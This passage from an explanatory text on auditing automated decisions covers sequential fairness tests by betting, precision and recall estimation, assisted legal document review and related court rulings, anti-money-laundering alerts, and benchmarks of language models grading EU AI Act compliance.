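The agency has to compare rates across many claims to find out whether the software refuses one group more often than another. A common measure is the selection-rate ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, and the ratio divides that rate by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the agency approves 140 of 200 claimants from group A and 160 of 200 from group B. The selection rates are 70 and 80 per cent, so the ratio for group A is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software uses ratios of this kind.

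Suppose the agency investigates whenever the ratio falls below 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US employment cases. Group A's approval ratio of 0.875 would not trigger an investigation. However, the software refused 30 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so claimants from A were one and a half times as likely to be refused. The two measures differ even more when refusals are rare. If the refusal rates were 3 and 1 per cent, the approval ratio would be 0.98, although claimants from A would be three times as likely to be refused. The person who specifies the check has to decide whether it should compare approval rates or refusal rates.

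The ratio also does not reflect how many claims it is based on. If the agency approved 7 out of 10 claims from A and 8 out of 10 from B, the ratio would again be 0.875, but one more refusal in group A would reduce it to 0.75. Even if the software approved both groups at the same rate of 80 per cent, samples of ten claims from each group would produce a ratio below 0.8 for group A about 16 per cent of the time. With 200 claims from each group, this would almost never happen. The agency therefore needs to test statistically whether chance could explain a gap before anyone investigates it.

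### The cost of testing every week

Such tests normally have a chosen risk of a false alarm, often 5 per cent, which is reasonable for a single audit. But if the agency tests each week's new claims separately for a year, the probability that fair software passes all 52 independent tests is 0.95^52, or about 7 per cent. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore about 93 per cent, and the agency should expect two or three a year.

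The agency might instead run the test each week on all the claims collected so far. The tests then overlap, so the probability of a false alarm is lower, but it remains well above 5 per cent. Statisticians call this "peeking". The usual guarantee holds only if the agency tests once, on a sample whose size it fixed in advance.

A simple correction makes each test stricter. The agency could allow a false-alarm risk of 2.5 per cent in the first week and halve it every week after that, so that the risks never add up to more than 5 per cent. By the tenth week, however, the agency would be testing at about 0.005 per cent and could easily overlook a real difference.

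### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a better method. An imaginary sceptic bets that a system is unfair as its decisions come in. If her wealth grows large enough, that is evidence that the system is unfair. In a simplified version with a fixed bet, the agency pairs each new claimant from group A with one from group B before looking at either outcome. For each pair, D is 1 if the agency refuses only the claimant from A, −1 if it refuses only the one from B, and 0 if it makes the same decision for both.

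The sceptic starts with a wealth W of 1 and multiplies it by (1 + λD) after each pair, where λ is the share of her wealth that she bets. After n pairs,

W = (1 + λD₁) × (1 + λD₂) × … × (1 + λDₙ).

With λ at 0.25, W grows by a quarter when the agency refuses only the claimant from A, and shrinks by a quarter when it refuses only the claimant from B. The agency raises an alarm if W reaches 20.

The line is at 20 to keep the false alarm rate to at most 5 per cent. If both groups have the same refusal rate, D is as likely to be 1 as −1, and the average multiplier is 1. If 1,000 agencies have fair software and each stops when its W reaches 20, their average wealth should never exceed 1, because choosing when to stop gives no advantage in a fair game. But if more than 50 of them reached 20, those agencies alone would hold more than 1,000 units, and since wealth is never negative, the average across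 all 1,000 would be above 1. So on average, no more than 50 of the 1,000 can ever raise a false alarm.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, a result from 1939. For a nonnegative process of this kind that starts at 1, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The bound holds for as long as the check runs, so the agency can look at W after every pair and stop whenever it likes.

If the software does treat the groups differently, W tends to grow. With refusal rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the agency refuses only the claimant from A in 24 per cent of pairs (0.3 × 0.8) and only the one from B in 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.2). Because W is a product, its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier:

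0.24 × ln(1.25) + 0.14 × ln(0.75) ≈ 0.0133 per pair.

W reaches 20 when the sum of these logarithms reaches ln(20), or about 3.0. At the average rate, this takes about 226 pairs. If 20 claimants from group A apply each week, the alarm would come after about eleven weeks, though it could come much earlier or later by chance.

The number of pairs depends heavily on the size of the bet, λ. With λ at 0.1, the same calculation gives about 369 pairs. With λ at 0.5, it gives about 11,000, because the losses then almost cancel out the gains. The agency does not know the gap in advance, so it cannot calculate the best bet. Chugg and colleagues therefore start λ at zero and adjust it after each pair based on the earlier results, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. A negative λ bets that the software treats group B worse, so the method can detect a difference in either direction. The false-alarm guarantee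 still holds as long as each bet is set before its outcome is known.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. If the refusal rates were 25 and 20 per cent, even the best fixed bet would need about 836 pairs, nearly four times as many as for a gap twice the size. But the method will eventually detect any constant difference, however small, so an agency that decides 100,000 claims a month might get an alarm over a gap that nobody considers important. To avoid this, it can choose a tolerance in advance and subtract it from D. Someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, because statistics can't settle that. With a tolerance of two percentage points, a bet of 0.25 would take about 362 pairs to detect the ten-point gap.

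Software can also become unfair after a period of fair decisions, for instance when it is updated. The fixed bet is slow to detect this. If both refusal rates were 20 per cent for the first 400 pairs, W would typically shrink to about 0.016, and the alarm would then take about 537 pairs instead of 226. The adaptive bet avoids much of this loss because it tends to stay small while there is no difference to bet on. Chugg and colleagues prove that a lasting change slows their test by at most a constant factor, but they give no such guarantee for a gap that opens and closes again.

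The two groups rarely apply at the same pace, so the sceptic can wait until each has at least one new claim, averaging the outcomes if a group has several. With more than two groups, the agency can run several games at once and raise the line in proportion to the number of games. Four groups need three comparisons, so the line for each rises from 20 to 60.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. They used data on credit defaults, health insurance and the US census. Repeated tests without a correction occasionally detected unfairness sooner, but only with false-alarm rates above 50 per cent. Tests with the halving correction were usually slower than betting. The experiments did not include other sequential methods, so they show only that betting is better than repeating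 an ordinary test, which is a fairly weak baseline. Later work, such as *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures* (2025), compares betting methods with one another.

If the agency has to stop collecting data before W reaches 20, Chugg and colleagues allow a final step. The agency draws a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 20 and raises the alarm if W is at least as large as the result. With W at 8, the probability of an alarm would be 40 per cent. This step is statistically valid and makes the test more sensitive, but an auditor would have to explain that her finding depended partly on a random draw, so the agency would probably do better to leave it out.

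### What an alarm leaves to people

An alarm is strong evidence that the refusal rates differ. It doesn't identify the cause or settle whether the difference is justified.

Suppose the software refuses 10 per cent of claims with complete documents and 50 per cent of claims with missing documents, whichever group the claimant belongs to. Half of group A's claims have missing documents, compared with a quarter of group B's. The overall refusal rate is therefore 30 per cent for group A and 20 per cent for group B, so the alarm is correct. But the gap disappears if the agency compares only claims with complete documents.

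Chugg and colleagues' method can test either comparison. Comparing all claimants tests statistical parity, while comparing only those who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having complete documents, tests conditional statistical parity. The agency could also test equality of opportunity by comparing only claimants who were entitled to the benefit, but reviewers would have to establish who was entitled. At twenty minutes a claim, 226 pairs would take them about 150 hours.

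Reviewers would also have to choose those claims carefully. The method can correct for a sample that includes some kinds of claim more often than others if every kind had some chance of selection and the agency knows or can estimate how the sample differs from the whole. It therefore cannot correct for a sample of only flagged claims.

Deciding whether missing documents are a legitimate reason for the gap requires legal judgment. The benefit may depend on proof of rent that any tenant can obtain, or the agency may be asking for a certificate that members of group A often cannot get, even though a bank statement would prove the same thing. The refusal rates would be the same in both cases, so someone has to find out why the documents are missing and whether the agency needs them.

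## Choosing which cases people review

The benefits agency's reviewers can read only a small share of the 100,000 claims it decides each month, so the checks largely determine which violations the reviewers find. In the original example, the checks caught 80 per cent of violations. Suppose the agency makes the checks more sensitive, so that they catch 90 per cent but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of lawful claims.

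At those rates, the checks flag 900 of the 1,000 violations and 4,950 (5 per cent) of the 99,000 lawful claims. Reviewers therefore receive 5,850 flagged claims, of which only 15 per cent are violations.

### The base rate

Most of the flags are false alarms because lawful claims outnumber violations by 99 to 1. Statisticians call the share of violations among all cases the base rate, or prevalence. If b is the base rate, r the share of violations that the check flags and f the share of lawful cases that it flags, then

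precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

With b at 0.01, r at 0.9 and f at 0.05, precision is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15 per cent. The same check would have a precision of 67 per cent if one decision in ten broke a rule, and below 2 per cent if only one in a thousand did. So if the agency repairs its software and violations become rarer, precision will fall even though the check works as well as before. A manager who judged the check by precision alone might conclude that it had got worse.

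A precision of 15 per cent can still be useful. Reviewers would find 900 violations in 5,850 flagged claims, compared with about 59 in the same number of claims drawn at random.

### Thresholds and review capacity

If the checks give each claim a score, the agency can choose the threshold above which a claim counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but creates more work. At twenty minutes a claim, the choice might look like this:

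| Claims flagged | Violations flagged | False alarms | Precision | Violations missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 600 | 1,800 | 25% | 400 | 800 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 | 20% | 200 | 1,333 |
| 5,850 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 | 1,950 |
| 10,850 | 950 | 9,900 | 9% | 50 | 3,617 |

Each step down the table takes more reviews per extra violation found than the one before. Going from 2,400 flags to 4,000 takes eight extra reviews for each extra violation, the next step takes about 19, and the last takes 100, or 33 hours of work. The agency might think 33 hours well spent on finding a disability payment that it wrongly stopped, but not on finding a letter that went out a day late. It can therefore set a lower threshold for the check on stopped payments than for the check on letters.

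Lowering a threshold helps only if someone reads the additional flags. The agency's five reviewers can still read only 2,400 claims a month, and the agency would need about twelve reviewers to read all 5,850.

### Estimating what the checks missed

The table assumes that the agency knows how many violations there are. In practice, it knows only how many its reviewers found among the flagged claims. If they found 900, the checks might have missed 100, for a recall of 90 per cent, or 900, for a recall of 50 per cent. The flagged claims would look the same either way, so the agency also has to review some of the claims that the checks passed.

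Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the 94,150 unflagged claims and find three violations. That is one in a thousand, so the checks probably missed about 94 violations in all. Estimated recall is then 900 out of 994, or about 91 per cent.

This estimate is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on only three violations. With three in 3,000, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.29 per cent. The checks could therefore have missed from 19 to 275 violations, which would put recall between roughly 77 and 98 per cent.

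The calculation also assumes that reviewers judge every case correctly, both in the sample and among the flagged claims. Each violation in the sample represents about 31 unflagged claims, so if a reviewer missed a fourth violation there, the recall estimate should have been 88 per cent. The estimate leaves out violations that reviewers consistently fail to recognise.

A smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If the checks missed 100 violations, a sample of 500 unflagged claims has a 59 per cent chance of containing none of them. But finding none is also compatible with about 560 misses, which would put recall at 62 per cent.

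Reading 3,000 unflagged claims takes 1,000 hours, so the agency may prefer to spread the work by reading 1,000 claims a month for a year. If it found 12 violations among those 12,000 claims, the interval for recall would narrow to about 85 to 95 per cent. But this would be an average over the year, so it could hide a month in which a software update broke one of the checks.

The agency could also sample more heavily where it expects misses. For example, reviewers might read one in five of the claims that scored just below the threshold and one in fifty of the rest. Each violation found in the first group then counts as five in the estimate, and each one found in the second counts as fifty. Without those weights, the agency would overstate the number of misses.

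### How assisted document review works

Lawyers have more than a decade of experience with this kind of validation. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over the documents that match the other side's requests, called responsive documents. A company may have to search a million emails to find a few thousand responsive ones. Technology-assisted review, which includes the predictive coding described earlier, reduces how many documents people have to read.

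Cormack and Grossman tested a method called continuous active learning in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014). A keyword search supplies the first batch of documents, and reviewers label each one as responsive or not. The software trains on those labels, scores the remaining documents and sends the highest-scoring ones to the reviewers. It then retrains with their new labels, and the cycle repeats until the reviewers have found enough responsive documents.

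The researchers compared continuous active learning with two alternatives on eight review tasks. One alternative trains the software on the documents it classifies with the least certainty, then stops training and ranks the rest. The other trains it on randomly chosen documents. Each task had 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25 to 3.92 per cent were responsive. To reach 75 per cent recall, reviewers using continuous active learning had to read 4,000 to 18,000 documents. With random training they had to read 7,000 to 99,000, even though the researchers used hindsight to pick the best training set size for each task. Training on uncertain documents came close to continuous active learning, but only when the training set size was also chosen with hindsight.

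The continuous method can also fail if the first batch contains too few responsive documents. In the task with the lowest share of responsive documents, a random first batch of 1,000 contained only two. Reviewers then had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75 per cent recall, compared with 6,000 when the first batch came from a keyword search.

The benefits agency would have a similar problem if it wanted to train software to recognize violations. A random batch of 1,000 claims would contain about ten violations, perhaps none of a rare kind, so the agency's findings from reviewing flagged claims would be a better start. It still needs random samples to estimate recall.

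These experiments were simulations that replayed labels from earlier reviews. The simulated reviewer made mistakes but, unlike real people, always labelled a given document the same way. In the four tasks from actual legal matters, the correct answers were the documents lawyers had eventually handed over, so a document everyone had overlooked counted as irrelevant. Cormack had also helped develop the winning method.

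Cormack and Grossman had previously compared assisted review with people reading documents unaided. Over five tasks, the assisted reviews averaged 77 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision, while the manual reviews averaged 59 and 32 per cent. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in average recall was not. Part of the gap may be because the assisted teams could consult the senior lawyer who later settled disputes about relevance, while the manual reviewers had that lawyer's written guidelines.

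### Sampling the discarded documents

Even when a review method has done well in experiments, lawyers don't know how many documents it missed in their own case. They can estimate this by having people read a random sample of the documents it discarded. The share of the sample that turns out to be responsive is called the elusion rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) cites court decisions from 2018 and 2023 that describe how this test can show whether a search was adequate. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

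A low elusion rate doesn't by itself mean high recall. In the agency's sample, the elusion rate was three in 3,000, or 0.1 per cent. Recall was about 91 per cent because reviewers had found 900 violations among the flags. If they had found only 94, the checks would have missed half of the violations at the same elusion rate.

### The terms on which courts accepted it

Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first opinion approving assisted review, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). According to *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026), the opinion allowed the method in appropriate cases with large volumes of documents, provided that the lawyers used a reasonable process with quality control and kept the cost in proportion to the case. The opinion, excerpted in *Selected Court Citations* (Grossman and Cormack), set the goal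 as higher recall and precision than another review method would achieve, so assisted review did not have to find every relevant document.

In a later opinion, *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), quoted in Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts will let a party use assisted review if it wants to. Courts have been less consistent about how much the other side may learn about the results. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose recall and prevalence but set no minimum for either. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* discusses another Uber case, in which the court wanted Uber to see samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, partly because deciding which posts are responsive can be subjective.

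In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches and then used Relativity aiR, a tool based on a large language model, to make the final decision about whether each of 204,444 documents was responsive. People checked samples from each category the tool assigned. The plaintiffs did not object to the tool's role, but they asked for elusion estimates and error rates. The judge denied the request because they had not shown a specific deficiency in the documents they received.

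ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party handing over documents has the data needed to measure elusion. The other side must therefore find a gap before it can see the figures that would reveal one. A benefits claimant would be in an even weaker position, because she sees only her own file and cannot tell how many similar violations the checks missed. If the agency wants claimants to trust its checks, it will have to publish its estimate of recall without waiting for proof that it needs to.

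In the LinkedIn arrangement, automation replaced human judgement of whether each document was responsive, although lawyers still had to answer for the search as a whole. An English tribunal was more cautious in December 2025. ComplexDiscovery reports that the tribunal found AI-assisted review generally acceptable when it supplements human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could cope with a case as complex as the one before it. Parties can also agree to stricter terms. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, they accepted rules for validating language-model review and disclosing the prompts, according to Twigger's podcast on discovery cases. Twigger says she would never have agreed to those rules herself.

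### Recent results with language models

Redgrave, a law firm, compared aiR with a 24-person team that used an older machine-learning tool. Both reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry. aiR found 88 per cent of the responsive documents and the team found 64 per cent. In *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron expected to see this headline result in every vendor's slides.

*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyses the data and argues that the two figures are not comparable. Both come from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert judged 73 responsive. The 95 per cent intervals are 78 to 94 per cent for aiR and 52 to 75 per cent for the team, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But aiR's figure counts every document the software selected, while the team's counts only those that the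 older tool selected and a junior reviewer then accepted. The junior reviewers rejected 34 per cent of the documents the expert considered responsive.

The ranking changes when both tools do the same task. If every document the software selects counts, the older tool's recall is 97 per cent and aiR's is 88. If the junior reviewers have the final say on both selections, the figures are 64 and 60 per cent. The older tool's 97 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool had selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for people to read.

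A third method, which Cormack and Grossman had developed themselves, roughly matched aiR after training on only 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels. It also let them choose any trade-off between recall and precision, whereas aiR's categories offered only two practical thresholds. The evidence comes from one legal matter, the opioid litigation, and they acknowledge that it was so widely publicised that the results may not carry over to less familiar cases.

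Precision varies even more than recall. In the Redgrave comparison, aiR's precision was 29 per cent, implying that it wrongly selected about 17 per cent of the irrelevant documents in the sample. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports 89 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision for the same tool on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier case, measured against human reviewers' labels. Recall was almost the same in both studies, but an organisation that relied on the second might expect far fewer false alarms than it would get in a collection like Redgrave's.

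To catch 90 per cent of violations with 85 per cent precision, a check at the benefits agency could wrongly flag only about 160 of the 99,000 lawful claims. If it wrongly flagged 17 per cent of them, reviewers would receive about 17,000 false alarms. Good precision is still possible with a low base rate. Cormack and Grossman note that older methods achieved precision above 65 per cent in collections where at most 1.5 per cent of the documents were relevant. The agency would have to test a tool on its own claims to know what precision to expect.

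### Anti-money-laundering alerts

Banks have a harder version of the agency's problem. Their software monitors transactions and raises an alert when something looks unusual, such as a series of cash deposits just below the amount the bank must report. An analyst investigates each alert and either closes it or sends a report to the authorities.

Suppose 100 of a bank's million transactions involve laundering, and its software has the same error rates as the agency's check. The software would flag 90 of the 100, along with 49,995 lawful transactions, so about one alert in 556 would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could flag only about one in 11,000 lawful transactions.

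The bank also has less reliable information about which alerts were correct. A reviewer at the benefits agency can usually compare a claim with the rule and tell whether the decision broke it. A bank analyst decides only whether a transaction is suspicious. Evidence of laundering may be in accounts at other banks, and the analyst may never learn what the authorities concluded. The share of alerts that analysts close is therefore not the same as the share that are false alarms, since some closed alerts may have involved laundering and some reported transactions may have been lawful.

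Random sampling would also reveal little about misses. The software in this example missed ten transactions among the roughly 950,000 it did not flag, so a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly contain none of them. Even if analysts could recognise laundering perfectly, an empty sample would be consistent with about 950 misses and a recall below 10 per cent. In document review, responsive documents are common enough for a sample of a few thousand to be informative.

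When a court convicts a bank's customer of money laundering, the bank can check whether its software raised an alert and whether an analyst closed it. This check can expose a faulty rule or a threshold that was too high, but the bank cannot use it to estimate recall reliably, because the launderers who get caught may be the ones whose transactions were easiest to notice.

Better software may not reduce analysts' work. Packin (2018) argues in *Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule* that growing regulatory requirements, including more requests for information, have offset many of the efficiency gains from compliance technology in finance. She also warns that businesses can use technology to evade regulation. If money launderers learn where a threshold lies, they can keep their transactions below it, and the bank can then learn little from its past alerts about what its software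 is missing now.

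## Language models as audit assistants

In document review, a language model sorts documents into those that match a request and those that don't. It can do more of an auditor's work because it takes ordinary text as input and produces it as output. At the benefits agency, a fixed check can confirm that a reasons letter went out within fourteen days, and a language model can report that the letter gives no reason beyond "you do not qualify". A language model can also compare a supplier's documentation with a legal text, propose test cases, summarise long records and draft findings.

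Some of these uses are riskier than others. A bad test case wastes a few minutes, because whoever runs it sees that it is useless. A bad summary is harder to catch, since people ask for summaries to avoid reading the original. A well-written draft finding may tempt a reviewer to sign it without examining the case.

Most public compliance tools still use fixed questions. Of the twelve tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, only two used AI. The researchers ran six invented systems through the eight questionnaire tools and collected 48 reports. The reports often left unclear whether the user was the system's provider or deployed it, although the two have different duties. Much of the advice was conditional or simply restated the law. The researchers warn that people who rely on such reports may wrongly believe they comply.

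A language model can ask about the particular system and cite the evidence for each conclusion, but it is less predictable than a questionnaire. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It turns a regulation into a checklist written as code, and a language model expands each item into factual and counterfactual questions about the case. For a consent rule, the model might ask whether the organisation obtained consent, and then what would follow if it had not. The paper reports assessments that are more accurate and better supported by evidence in privacy and data protection scenarios. A lawyer can also inspect the checklist before anyone uses it, which is much harder with a model's general knowledge of the law.

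### One assessment, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency buys new claims software and wants to know whether it meets Article 14 of the EU's AI law, which covers human oversight. Article 14 requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. The supplier provides a 300-page technical file.

An auditor gives the model the file, the text of Article 14 and instructions that divide the article into separate requirements. For each requirement, the model must give a grade from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), the exact passages that support the grade, and any passages that count against it. The model must also report when it finds no evidence.

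The model returns a grade of 4 for the power to reverse an output, along with a sentence from page 41: "Caseworkers can override any recommendation." An ordinary program then searches the file for those words, which takes almost no computation and catches invented quotations.

The reviewer opens page 41, reads the text around the sentence, and finds that the sentence is genuine and relevant. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes a lawyer who clicks into each citation and then looks for gaps in the analysis, considering how separate provisions and definitions affect one another. The reviewer likewise searches the rest of the file for "override". On page 187 she finds that a refusal takes effect after 48 hours unless a supervisor has approved an override. She lowers the grade to 2 because, if supervisors usually take three days, caseworkers can rarely stop a refusal in time.

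The model's citation was accurate, but its assessment was wrong because it left out a passage. Checking the citations can only show whether the cited passages support the conclusion. To find out what the model omitted, someone has to search the file independently or read part of it in full.

Even a perfect reading of the file would show only what the supplier wrote, so the reviewer asks a caseworker to override a test refusal in the software and checks whether the payment continues. She then records the versions of the file, the model and the instructions, and her reason for changing the grade.

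### How closely models match lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested the central step of this process, in which a model grades a technical file against one article of the AI law. The paper cites estimates that assessing a system under the law can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500, which helps explain the interest in automating such assessments.

Real technical files are rarely public, so the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The model first described systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. It then wrote instructions for how each system should comply with or breach one of five articles, covering risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote the excerpts from those instructions. The researchers steered a third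 of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers labelled the excerpts. All listed regulation as a specialism, though few were experts in the AI law. Three of them independently graded each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied, and explained their grades. They also rated how plausible the excerpt was as a real company's documentation, with a median of 4 out of 5.

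The experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one who tended to grade almost a point lower than the others and one who tended to grade 0.6 points higher. Excluding them would have raised alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept their grades to avoid choosing data after seeing the results. In the most extreme case, a credit-scoring system received grades of 1, 5 and 5 for risk management.

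Ten language models then graded the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's grade with the median of the three experts' grades. Their main measure was weighted kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point error counts sixteen times as much as a one-point error. Results for six of the models were:

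| Model | Weighted kappa | Same grade as expert median | Higher grade | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

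The best model's kappa of 0.863 and the lawyers' alpha of 0.651 do not show that the model was more reliable than the lawyers, because the two statistics measure different kinds of agreement. Alpha compares individual lawyers with one another, while kappa compares a model with the lawyers' median, which reduces the effect of individual differences. If three lawyers grade an excerpt 3, 4 and 5, a model that answers 4 agrees perfectly with the median even though no two of the lawyers agree. On the credit-scoring excerpt, a model that answered 5 would also have matched the median exactly, although one of the three lawyers thought a violation very likely.

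The direction of a model's errors matters more to an auditor than its overall score. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median about equally often, but when they were wrong, Grok 4 mostly graded too high and Gemini 2.5 Pro too low. A grade that is too low is like a false alarm, because the reviewer checks the file and can correct the grade. A grade that is too high may end the enquiry, so a problem in the file could be missed. If the agency reviewed only files with low grades, o3 mini would be a poor choice even though its kappa looks respectable.

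Instructions can change this balance. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair", its average excess over the experts fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. Removing the text of the law from its input reduced kappa to 0.654. An agency that edits the instructions should therefore test the check again. Training on legal material did not guarantee good results, since two smaller open models tuned for legal work scored 0.183 and 0.596, below every general model in the comparison.

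### From synthetic files to real audits

The lawyers' labels are an uncertain guide to what was wrong with each file. The researchers steered 80 excerpts towards violations, and those excerpts received 240 grades. The lawyers gave only 141 grades of 1 or 2 across the whole dataset, so at least 99 of the 240 must have been 3 or higher. The generating model may not always have written the intended defect, the defect may have been too slight to break the law, or the lawyers may have overlooked it. The benchmark provides no way to distinguish these explanations, and a model that found a defect all three lawyers missed would lose marks for it.

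The benchmark's mix of cases may also differ from what an auditor sees. Precision depends on how common violations are, and nobody knows what share of AI systems on the European market break the law, so an organisation can't assume that the benchmark's precision figure applies to its own audits.

Each excerpt also deals with one article, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant pages in a long file. In the claims software example, a benchmark excerpt might include both the sentence on page 41 and the one on page 187. In a real audit, the model would have to connect them across 146 pages. The compliance professionals Marino and colleagues interviewed also described assessments as long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An auditor who is unsure what "override" means can ask the supplier, but the models in the benchmark had to grade from fixed text.

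Finally, the fictional excerpts describe their systems' defects, at least when the generating model followed its instructions, but a real supplier wants to pass the audit and may leave a defect out of the file, or may not know about it. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could also manipulate their documentation to get a good grade from a model. High agreement on these excerpts therefore supports using a model to find weaknesses in what a supplier has written, but it is hardly evidence that the model would find weaknesses the supplier has not written about. The researchers call the benchmark a starting point, not a sign that models are ready for legal practice.

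That caution also applies to the Inspector in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, because the paper suggests a language model as one way to make the diagnosis.

### Finding the right paragraph

Later benchmarks for the AI law mostly test other skills. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), for instance, demonstrates its dataset by having a system classify the risk level of AI applications. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) has the most useful benchmark for judging citations, a set of 110 open-ended questions. Experts wrote or edited the questions and listed the points a correct answer must contain and the provisions it should cite.

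The German company regenold used the questions in a public challenge. Four companies and a university laboratory entered assistants they had built for regulatory work. The organisers compared these with three ordinary systems, including one that combined GPT-5.5 with web search and another that combined it with a tool that retrieves excerpts. Only two of the five specialist assistants beat all three ordinary systems on the overall score, which rewarded speed and brevity as well as legal accuracy. On the strictest measure of correctness, which required an answer to include every listed point, the best systems answered about nine questions in ten correctly.

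Every system found the right article more often than the right paragraph within it. GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99 per cent of the expected articles and annexes but only 90 per cent of the expected references at the more detailed level. The weakest ordinary system cited 83 and 54 per cent. One question was which duties apply to AI systems that interact directly with people. The expected answer cited two paragraphs of Article 50, and every system omitted at least one of them.

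Citing the wrong paragraph of the right article can be worse than citing the wrong article, because the error is harder to notice. Article 14 contains both the duty to design a system so that people can oversee it and the list of things those people must be able to do. If the model cites the design duty when the problem is that people can't do something on the list, a reviewer who recognises "Article 14" may not look further. She therefore has to read the cited paragraph as carefully as the passage from the file.

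Asking the model to check its own answer doesn't replace this work. In the harder version of the challenge, each question followed a longer conversation, and the user then suggested that the answer might contain invented material. GPT-5.5 with web search got fewer questions fully right (85 per cent, down from 89), while the weakest ordinary system improved from 71 to 77 per cent. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the challenge may help a model repair a poor first answer.

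Some of the recorded mistakes are debatable. One question was whether a system that removes duplicate information for a high-risk use is itself high-risk. The expected answer was a clear "no", and the tested systems nearly always failed because they answered "not necessarily" or gave a similar hedge. The organisers concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. A compliance officer might well prefer the cautious answer, at least until someone has looked at the system. The answer key also follows the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the amendments that took effect that July.

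Another language model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. A person reviewed 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them, although the model had changed two when it marked the answers again. Fifty agreements are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

Comparing a model's verdicts with another model's is much weaker evidence of accuracy than comparing them with an expert's. *CXBench* (2026) uses a model to judge whether AI agents followed the required process in regulated customer service. Different versions of the judge agreed on about 92 per cent of 720 records, but the paper notes that this measures consistency, not accuracy, and related models can share the same errors. An expert labelled 120 other records, but the developers used those labels to refine the judge, so they can't also serve as an independent test of it.

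### Searching for failures together

Besides grading files, an auditor can examine a decision system by feeding it test cases and looking for wrong outputs. A language model can write these cases much faster than a person can, but the hard part is deciding what to test.

AdaTest, an early tool, had a language model propose new tests similar to those a user had already collected. The user discarded invalid tests and judged whether the audited system passed the others. But users couldn't see how the model determined similarity, and they had little control over what kinds of tests it proposed next. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) extended AdaTest into AdaTest++ to give users more control.

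Users of AdaTest++ can request tests in plain language. A tree shows the topics they have covered, with the number of passed and failed tests in each. People often refine their idea of a correct answer as they see more examples, so users can also mark a result "not sure", which moves it to a separate folder.

To find out how experienced auditors search, the researchers watched six experts, each with more than seven years of research on the social effects of algorithms. In sessions of about an hour, the experts thought aloud while they tested software that classifies text as positive or negative. They spent twenty minutes working from scratch and another twenty building on failures that others had found. Half tested a general classifier and half tested one meant for employee reviews.

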